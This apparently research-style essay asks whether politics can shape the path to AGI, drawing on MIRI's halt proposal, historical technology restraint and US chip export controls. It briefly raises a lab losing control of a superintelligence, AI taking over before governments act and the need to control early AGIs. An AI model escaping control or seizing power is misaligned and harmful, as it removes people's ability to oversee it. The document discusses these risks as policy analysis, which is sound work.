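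Small causes have lasting effects only if nothing corrects them. Suppose a random event each year makes AGI arrive earlier or later, with a standard deviation of one year. If every shift is permanent, the standard deviation of the total after 25 years is √25, or 5 years. If half the accumulated shift disappears each year, because rivals pick up the projects that others drop, the standard deviation never exceeds √(1/(1 − 0.25)), or about 1.15 years.

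Barnett and colleagues in effect assume that rivals will largely make up for any one team's failure or delay, and their cases of simultaneous invention are some evidence for this. But no rival would have made up for the loss of civilisation in a nuclear war. The power-law argument is therefore strong for irreversible events, such as a laboratory losing control of a superintelligence, but weak for the date of an invention that several teams are pursuing.

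Even where the argument is strong, it may be better evidence for the role of chance than for that of politics. Petrov might well have made the same judgement under a different Soviet leader, and a different officer on the same shift might have made another. But political decisions had led two hostile states to keep missiles ready to launch and had let so much depend on one officer's judgement. Governments can't choose who will be on duty in a crisis, but they can influence how much depends on that person. They could do the same for AI, for example by requiring several people to approve the release of a dangerous model.

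Chance also affects government policy. In 2026 the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, alarmed American officials. Leicht told ChinaTalk that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, became deeply involved in AI policy because worried banks had contacted his department. The resulting policy relies on giving defenders early access to a model so that they can patch their software. Leicht thinks this makes little sense for biological weapons, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against every pathogen a model might design. He attributes such outcomes to "incidental happenstance". If he is right, the details of AI policy could easily have been different, but that does not mean anyone could have steered them, since an advocate can hardly plan which official will hear of a danger first.

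### Buying time for alignment

The case for a treaty to halt AI development starts from technical difficulty, which people usually cite as a reason to think politics matters less. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. If researchers cannot solve alignment sooner, the remaining option is to delay superintelligence, and only governments can make every developer wait.

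Let C be the number of years until superintelligence on the present course, A the number of years that alignment research needs, and D the delay that governments impose. Researchers solve alignment in time if

A ≤ C + D.

Nobody knows A, but invented numbers can show how its size affects the value of delay. Suppose C is 5 years and researchers have the same chance of success at every moment. The probability of a solution within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average time needed. A ten-year delay raises t from 5 to 15.

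| Average time needed (m) | Chance of success without delay | Chance with a ten-year delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 years | 92% | almost 100% |
| 10 years | 39% | 78% |
| 100 years | 5% | 14% |

A fixed delay helps most when alignment is moderately hard. If alignment is extremely hard, a ten-year delay achieves little, and safety requires a halt that lasts until the problem is solved. Scher and colleagues propose a halt with no fixed end, which might last for decades.

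Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation) and require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

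The agreement would also restrict research, since better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, training a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ in ten years, too few to require approval. Monitoring is practical only because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Political control is therefore needed because alignment is hard and possible because these chips are scarce, so the proposal depends on technology in both respects.

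One objection is that AI could do the alignment research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that people would first need to align or control those systems well enough to get useful work from them. AI's recent success in mathematics is some evidence that AI could do the research, but weaker evidence for research whose results are hard to check, and it gives little reassurance about control.

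Leicht objects to an indefinite halt to frontier AI on political grounds. He expects it would crash the stock market, and he told ChinaTalk that no government will knowingly cause a crash. A halt would also freeze a field in which America leads while China went on improving its chips. America would want limits on Chinese chipmaking in return, and these would be very hard to verify. He is more hopeful about a modest, coordinated slowdown that moves some compute from training new models to using existing ones.

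A halt would also give governments new powers to track chips and question researchers, which a repressive state could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they think the present course is worse. They estimate that, if anyone managed to align superintelligence, the present course would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

They admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, although they believe it would if leaders understood the danger. Their argument is about what people need from politics, and it gives little reason to expect that politics will provide it. If alignment is hard and governments do nothing, technical difficulty decides the outcome, though politics would still have been primary in the sense that it was the factor people could have changed.

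### Whether governments will want control

The alignment researcher Seth Herd is more optimistic about political will. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (Herd, 2026) compares despair about government inaction on AI to despair about COVID in January 2020, shortly before governments imposed lockdowns. Herd argues that people seldom extrapolate trends but respond once a danger is obvious, and that public opinion can then tip towards panic. He also thinks national security officials will notice the danger before most politicians do, because looking for threats is their job.

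Governments would have the means to take control of AGI. In an earlier post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Herd noted that governments have a monopoly on force, and that a few armed officials could tell a company that the government wants a say in every important decision. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also argues that a company's own government starts with far more hard power than the company and can take control of it. Both arguments fail if AI changes the balance of power before officials notice, and Herd is not sure that governments will act before AI can take over.

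Public opinion can move fast. Fortune (2026) reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup separately found that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, when an even three-way split became majority opposition. But people can see and hear a data centre, and they may react more slowly to a danger inside a computer.

Herd's commenters doubt that AI will ever matter enough to voters. One pointed out that many groups think their own cause is the most important, and that successful politicians learn to ignore them. Another feared that if a presidential candidate took up AI safety, the other party would turn against it. A third thought that focusing on the next president wastes time that people could spend on political action now. On the earlier post, a commenter argued that technology companies could punish hostile politicians by adjusting what voters see online. Herd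 replied that this might work for Google and Meta, but that OpenAI and Anthropic do not control such media. He conceded that AI currently matters little to most voters, and said he should have made it clearer that his argument depends on further AI progress.

The response to COVID also suggests that an AI disaster might not lead to effective restraints. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* notes that the pandemic caused 15 million to 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have done surprisingly little since to prevent another. It argues that an AI disaster would lead to effective restraints only if it came early enough, shocked and surprised people, and made them blame AI and turn against its further development. After an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators might never establish where the pathogen came from, and governments might want more AI to develop treatments. A cyberattack could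 likewise increase demand for AI defences. The post concludes that there may well be no warning that produces an adequate response.

*Warning shots*, a post that supports Herd, replies that politicians may not need a disaster, because AI threatens their own lives as well as their voters'. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. A commenter answers that most people change their beliefs only after something visceral happens, though a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

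The nuclear comparison supports the claim that governments can recognise a danger early. But the American government responded to that danger by building the bomb, partly because it feared Germany would get it first. A government that took control of an AI laboratory for national security might slow the work to make it safer, or speed it up to stay ahead of China.

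## Historical comparisons with other technologies

Both sides argue from past technologies. Those who think AGI is inevitable cite nuclear weapons and smuggled machinery, while their critics cite cancelled reactors and the absence of cloned people. Four questions make these cases easier to compare: how large and how quick an advantage the technology gave, whether anything else could do the same job, how easily outsiders could see the work, and how long restraint lasted. The answers to the first three might explain the fourth.

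Barnett and colleagues put most weight on whether a technology has substitutes. They think a technology is easy to restrict when something else works about as well for nearly the same price. Americans who go without nuclear power can burn gas, so they consider its history weak evidence about whether technology in general can be controlled. They propose testing that question on technologies that do something nothing else can.

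It also matters who holds back. A country that declines a technology its neighbours adopt shows that a country can survive without it, but does not stop its use elsewhere.

### Civilian nuclear power

American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors by 1975, according to official counts in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. This was before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which Leicht, following the popular account, blames for stalling American nuclear power.

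| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1966–1974 | 217 | 16 | 55 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1990 | 0 | 68 | 112 |

The number of operable reactors kept rising until 1990 because utilities finished many of the plants they had ordered before the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out in *Three Mile Island* that about 40% of cancellations also came before the accident.

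Koomey and Hultman give a fuller explanation in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011). Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% a year after the oil shocks. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a plant that takes years to build and earns nothing until it opens.

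Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They start from a goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, although utilities ordered only 259 in that period. Still, orders can't fall below zero, so the figures don't rule out that the accident prevented a later recovery.

Even if cost was the main problem for nuclear power, politics may have caused part of it. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. Excluding interest, reactors that were under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and completed afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

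Regulation, too, explains only part of the rise in nuclear construction costs. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) attributes 72% of the cost increase for one standard plant design between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering services and supervision. Safety staff's direct interference with construction accounted for roughly 30% of the increase in the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, between 1976 and 2017. Poor management also contributed. One set of interviews found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of problems such as missing tools and crews getting in each other's way.

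Other countries controlled nuclear construction costs better than the United States. South Korea built a standard design repeatedly, and its construction costs fell by about half between reactors begun in 1972 and 1997. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares 349 reactors in seven countries and concludes that rising costs are not inherent to the technology. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2017) disputes that analysis. If Lovering and colleagues are right, American policy did a good deal to make the alternatives to nuclear power look cheap.

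The substitutes test explains some of the differences between countries. France had little oil, and after the 1973 oil crisis it built enough reactors to supply about 70% of its electricity. Italy also imports most of its fuel, but Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its last plant by 1990. When a later government tried to build reactors again, 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop.

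Giving up nuclear power did real but bearable harm. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The added operating cost is well under 0.1% of Germany's annual output. Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that voters can make a country give up a useful technology for decades, but weak evidence about whether they would do so if rivals could use the technology to overtake them.

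### Nuclear weapons

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible". According to the newsletter Obsolete, he was consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. Barnett and colleagues make the related argument that nuclear weapons are so much more powerful than the alternatives that many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

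Most countries that could have tried to build nuclear weapons never obtained them. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, the two ways to make the material for a bomb. Ten of them obtained nuclear weapons. Other scholars count as many as 69 capable states, but only by including every country with a civil nuclear programme.

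*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) finds that 31 states explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 of them started one, and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. So 14 states considered a programme without starting one, and seven started one but gave up before acquiring deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, which leaves the nine nuclear-armed states listed by SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments.

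In March 1963, President Kennedy said he could see 15, 20 or even 25 countries having the bomb in the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Only nine have it today, but treaties may not explain the whole difference. Kennedy wanted a test ban that year and had reason to stress the danger, and some countries might have chosen not to build a bomb even without treaties because bombs are expensive.

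Whitlark and Mehta think policy affected how many countries got nuclear weapons. They write that the small number of nuclear states "is not an accident of history", because Washington and Moscow had worked since the 1960s to limit the spread. The United States used sanctions, sabotage and the threat of force against countries it caught trying to build nuclear weapons. It also protected its allies, and West Germany used its ability to make bomb material to bargain hard over what it would get in return for not building a bomb.

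This complicates the substitutes test. A nuclear bomb has no good technical substitute, but an American promise of protection was a partial substitute for West Germany. Politicians created that promise, and they can also let it weaken. Tytti Erasto of SIPRI told DW, the German broadcaster, that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both countries had long supported disarmament.

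None of this restraint stopped the first bomb. The United States built one within about three years of starting a full-scale programme, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed by 1964. The record favours Barnett and colleagues on whether somebody will build a decisive weapon, but it favours their critics on how many countries end up with it and which ones. A country deciding whether to build the first AGI is in the position of the United States in 1942, so the later success of non-proliferation is very little evidence about that decision.

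### Cloning, encryption and textile machinery

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Britain outlawed the reproductive cloning of humans in 2001, and many other countries passed similar laws, though the United States has no federal ban. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person.

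Critics of inevitability can fairly describe the record on human cloning as nearly thirty years of worldwide restraint. Barnett and colleagues point to cloning's slow benefits as a reason to discount the case, and there is also a practical reason. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. A clinic that tried the same with humans would have needed many donated eggs and put women through many failed pregnancies, and most people who wanted a child had easier ways to have one. The bans have therefore held under little pressure.

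Encryption put governments under much more pressure. For years the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies kept a copy of each chip's key so they could listen in when legally authorized. Few people wanted encryption that the government could unlock, and the plan was effectively defunct within about three years. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining export restrictions in January 2000.

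Barnett and colleagues say these efforts to control encryption collapsed within five years as software spread over the internet. They are right that the controls weakened, but they describe the government as harsher than it was. They call the Clipper Chip's backdoor mandatory, although using the chip was officially voluntary. They also say the government prosecuted developers, but investigators dropped their case against the best-known one, Phil Zimmermann, in 1996 without charging him. Zimmermann had written PGP, a free encryption program that anyone with a copy could duplicate at no cost.

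The policy also faced domestic opposition from software companies, which complained about losing foreign sales, and from civil liberties groups, which fought the controls in court and in Congress. Its collapse was therefore partly a political defeat, and a government facing weaker opponents might have kept the controls longer. The controls still affected security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak encryption that software makers had once produced for export.

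Britain's attempt to keep its machinery in the country lasted much longer. Parliament banned the export of cotton and linen machinery in 1774 and did not fully repeal the restrictions until 1843. Until 1824, skilled workers could not legally emigrate to practise their trades abroad. Barnett and colleagues note that people smuggled the designs out anyway and that industries developed elsewhere in Europe and in the United States.

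Smuggling took time, however, and the designs were not enough without someone who could build from them. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford in 1771. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in a similar English mill, left for America in 1789 and had Arkwright-style machines running in Rhode Island the next year, 19 years after Cromford opened. The ban can't explain all of that delay, since America was short of mechanics and capital, but a law that kept even a few men like Slater at home would have prolonged British dominance. American restrictions on chip exports have a similar aim, though no emigrant could reproduce a chip factory from memory.

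### Technologies that societies declined

Most of these examples come from people who already had a thesis to defend. AI Impacts has tried to be more systematic by looking for "resisted technological temptations", cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly fall on others. By 2023 it had studied three such cases, and Korzekwa (2023) summarises the results in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

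Two of the three technologies are nuclear power and geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates geoengineering's possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at about a thousandth of that. Yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, though it is hard to show this without experiments.

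The remaining case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for a COVID vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route. Korzekwa thinks regulators' incentives explain much of the delay, since people blame regulators for approving something harmful but seldom for failing to approve something good.

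Korzekwa's own biggest doubt about these cases is about who would have received the money. A vaccine maker that finished two months sooner might have earned little extra, and a country that cooled the planet would have cooled its rivals too. Barnett and colleagues make a claim about technologies that put the adopter ahead of everyone else, and a shared benefit does not do that, however large. These cases may therefore be a less serious problem for the inevitability thesis than the enormous sums suggest.

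Korzekwa also found that a few people can have a large influence early in a technology's development. The Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on geoengineering research with a 2006 paper, and within two years annual publications in the field had increased more than twentyfold. AI research is well past the stage where a taboo among a few hundred scientists could contain it.

Drago adds cases from ancient history. The Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but never used wheeled vehicles on them. Greek craftsmen made a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

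These are good counterexamples to the claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They are much weaker as examples of political control, because a society can fail to pursue a technology without anyone deciding against it, and no Maya ruler is known to have considered carts and rejected them.

### Speeding a technology up

Politics can also make a technology arrive sooner. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the government to shape AI progress, cites nuclear fission, spaceflight and mRNA in *Preparing for Launch* as technologies whose course the United States changed. Drago cites the Moon landing, which depended more on government coordination than on markets. Kennedy proposed it to Congress on 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit. NASA's budget rose to more than 4% of federal spending in 1966, and two Americans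 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969.

Drago thinks the Apollo programme brought some technologies forward by decades and gave makers of integrated circuits a stable early market. He complains that the Mechanize team dismisses it as useless. But what happened after Apollo gives the determinists some support. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, after Congress had cut NASA's budget, and nobody has walked there since. A government could pay for a technology long before anyone had a commercial reason to want it, but starting early did not create commercial demand.

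With solar power, the early start did help create a market. Panels were too expensive for most uses in the 1990s, when Japan began subsidising them for homes. Germany followed in 2000 with a law that guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. Panel costs have fallen by about 95% over the last few decades, according to MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*

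The cost of a technology often follows a learning curve, falling by a roughly constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. If x is cumulative production, cost is proportional to x⁻ᵇ for some constant b, and the learning rate is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. People usually quote a rate of about 20% for solar panels. At that rate, a 95% fall in cost takes about 13.4 doublings (0.8¹³·⁴ ≈ 0.05), or roughly 11,000-fold growth in cumulative production.

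Subsidies change how fast production doubles. Suppose, hypothetically, that it would double every five years without subsidies and every two years with them. The same fall in cost would then take 27 years instead of 67. A policy can thus advance a technology by forty years without changing the relationship between experience and cost. The learning curve is compatible with both Drago's view that governments deliberately created a substitute and the determinist view that they only sped up a fall in cost that would have happened anyway.

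A subsidy works only if the technology gets cheaper in response. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate a learning rate of −115% for American reactors, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Unlike solar panels, which factories mass-produce to an identical design, each reactor is assembled by construction crews at a different site.

Korzekwa points out that when countries stopped building nuclear reactors, they also stopped learning how to build them cheaply, which made the next reactor harder to justify. A ban on using a technology can therefore slow its development, though perhaps less so for AI, since companies could keep using their models in-house.

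### Where AGI would fit

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and someone else might reasonably change a few of them.

| Technology | Advantage to an adopter | Substitutes | Visibility of the work | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Modest | Good | High | Decades, in some countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large and quick | An ally's protection, for some | Fairly high | Since 1945 for most states, but not for the first builders |
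| Human cloning | Small and slow | Good | Low | Nearly 30 years, worldwide |
| Strong encryption | Large and quick | Poor | Very low | Under ten years after the Clipper proposal |
| Textile machinery | Large, over decades | Poor | Low | About 20 years before America had it |
| Geoengineering | Large but shared | Slow | High | Since the 1970s |

Countries often delay technologies, and they often differ widely in how they treat them. There is no case in which every capable country permanently refused a technology that would have given it a quick and decisive advantage. Whether a technology can be restricted seems to depend on how easy it is to detect, as well as on whether it has substitutes. Nuclear weapons and strong encryption both had few substitutes, but enrichment plants are large and need rare materials, whereas the encryption program PGP fitted on a floppy disk. The Soviet Union signed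 the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. That programme would have been much harder to hide if it had needed factories the size of enrichment plants.

Barnett and colleagues cite four failed attempts to control a technology: nuclear weapons, industrial machinery, encryption, and the printing press, which Catholic monarchies tried to censor. Four cases are far too few to establish that refusal is impossible. If governments permanently refused 30% of decisive technologies, four independent cases would still all end in failure 24% of the time (0.7⁴). These cases were also chosen because they were failures, rather than at random.

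AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has the opposite problem. It describes how its researchers look for possible cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose a promising one to study. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint fails. Counting all decisive technologies would be difficult anyway, because one that everybody refused would never have had the chance to prove decisive, and historians would probably regard it as a bad idea.

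Every column of the table is uncertain for AGI. Its advantage could be greater than that of nuclear weapons, or negative if nobody can control it. Drago hopes that AI which assists workers will be an adequate substitute for AGI. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are easy to see, but Korzekwa notes that outsiders may struggle to tell whether one is training an AI or updating a search engine. He also points out that the dangers of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount people built. Two reactors are about twice as worrying as one, so preventing half of them does about half as much good as preventing them all. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, limiting AI as successfully as campaigners limited nuclear power would still not be enough.

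The lengths of past delays are also hard to apply to AGI. America fell behind during its nineteen years without Arkwright's machines, but it had time to catch up. A fast takeoff might not leave enough time for that, so a government that could delay its rivals only briefly might still determine who ended up in charge.

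## Effects of chip export controls and data-centre opposition

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold back China's AI industry by withholding advanced chips. More recently, American towns have begun voting against the data centres that house such chips. Compute is the main physical input to AI, so if politics can change the path to AGI, the effects should be visible in these two cases. Both loosely resemble natural experiments, in which an event outside researchers' control changes one condition for one group but not for a similar group. However, China and the United States already differed in many ways in 2022, and the towns that voted were not randomly selected.

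### Why governments can control chips

Few companies can supply the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. NVIDIA designs most of the best chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Printing the densest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. American law covers many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, so the US government can bar a Taiwanese manufacturer from supplying a Chinese customer.

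Limits on chip sales reduce the compute China can buy now, while limits on lithography machines reduce the number of advanced chips it can make for itself. The limits on machines take longer to have an effect but are harder to get around. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on computing speed and on the speed of the links between chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which computed as fast as its best chip but had slower links. A year later the administration closed that loophole with new rules, which the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described at the time as broadening and strengthening the controls. Since November 2023, companies with headquarters in China have needed a licence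 for advanced chips even when their data centres are elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, reminded exporters of this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026).

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export licensing to most of the world. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

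The new administration was sometimes stricter than its predecessor and sometimes more lenient. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with the earlier rules. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued in *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* that such moves might buy time but could not replace attracting talent and funding research. The administration relented on the H20 that summer. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS had pressed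 his staff to approve sales faster.

The US tightened its chip export controls again in November 2026. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes a rule that requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where Chinese companies had been renting time on hardware they could not legally buy. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule instead of Commerce's BIS, which normally drafts such rules, and a former State Department official said Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". The rule came about a week after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied Trump for looser controls, resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive. It also came in the week Trump was due to visit China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to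 China* (2026).

This is good evidence that the details of chip policy are politically contingent. One administration blocked a weak chip and approved a stronger one within a year, and the outcome seems to have depended partly on which department drafted the policy. But since 2022 no president of either party has let NVIDIA sell its best chips in China. A determinist could fairly say that rivalry with China fixed the general policy and that individuals only changed how powerful a chip could be sold there.

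### China's compute

The United States has received 72% of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. That is a ratio of about seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one.

China cannot make up the difference with its own chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of NVIDIA's output. Huawei's newest chip is also only about a seventh as powerful as NVIDIA's B300, so the total computing power Huawei produces is roughly 1/25 of NVIDIA's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the best lithography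 machines, and they doubt that Chinese equivalents will be ready before 2030.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia can supply to its computers. They then used sales records to work out which chips were probably inside. Their central estimate is that the campus has as much compute as 81,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute.

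Chinese companies can use more compute than the chips inside China provide. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report from ServerNews whose title means "China gets around US sanctions through the cloud", cites an estimate that they have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as an H100, so Huawei's whole output for 2026 is equivalent to roughly 750,000 H100s. So Chinese companies seem to rent more compute abroad than Huawei adds in a year. If officials can enforce the November rule, it may reduce China's access to compute more than a ban on direct sales would.

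Beijing is also responsible for some of the shortage. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval to import them in bulk, and that NVIDIA has stopped shipping more. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, so the chips held in Hong Kong amount to about four-fifths of Huawei's annual output. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, though it might care less about that if Washington had never cut off supplies. Even so, the compute gap in late 2026 is no longer a simple measure of what American policy has achieved.

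### A much smaller gap in capability

Most estimates of how far China lags behind the US compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the gap between the two types roughly approximates the gap between the countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a composite index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI uses a different index and averages over the year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the British government's AI Security Institute's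 *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cover only hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Estimate | Subject | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---:|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
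| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 months |

The lag is probably longer than the smallest estimates. Developers can train on public test questions, knowingly or not, which may be why open-weight models do worse on secret ones. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months.

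The cybersecurity figures show no sign that the controls had widened the gap by mid-2026. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI estimated for most of 2025.

Raschka's method also puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Export controls can't explain the gap, since Amazon can buy any chip it can afford. Amazon may not have been trying to match the frontier, but a company evidently needs more than access to chips to get close.

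### Why the compute gap shows up so little

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the compute in the leading training runs grows at that rate too, and better algorithms make it go three times as far each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the leader's effective compute grows 3 × 2.5, or 7.5 times, a year. A follower who is equally skilled but has only 1/R of the leader's compute then reaches the leader's present level after

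lag = ln R / ln 7.5 years.

A 7.2-to-1 disadvantage in compute means a lag of only 0.98 years in capability, because the frontier moves so fast.

That is still longer than most of the measured gaps. One likely reason is that companies don't spend all their compute on training. If the American companies spend 20% of theirs on training their best models and the Chinese companies spend 50%, the ratio in training compute is 7.2 × 0.2/0.5, or about 2.9, and the lag falls to six months. These percentages are invented, but there is some evidence that Chinese companies run short of compute when serving customers. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own chips.

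Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the lag further by sparing the follower much of the expensive experimentation that the leader had to do. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Officials who defend the controls have some reason to prefer the first explanation, because it attributes China's progress to copying rather than to a failure of the controls. Distillation is much more useful for catching up with the leader than for overtaking it, because it requires a model that somebody else has already built.

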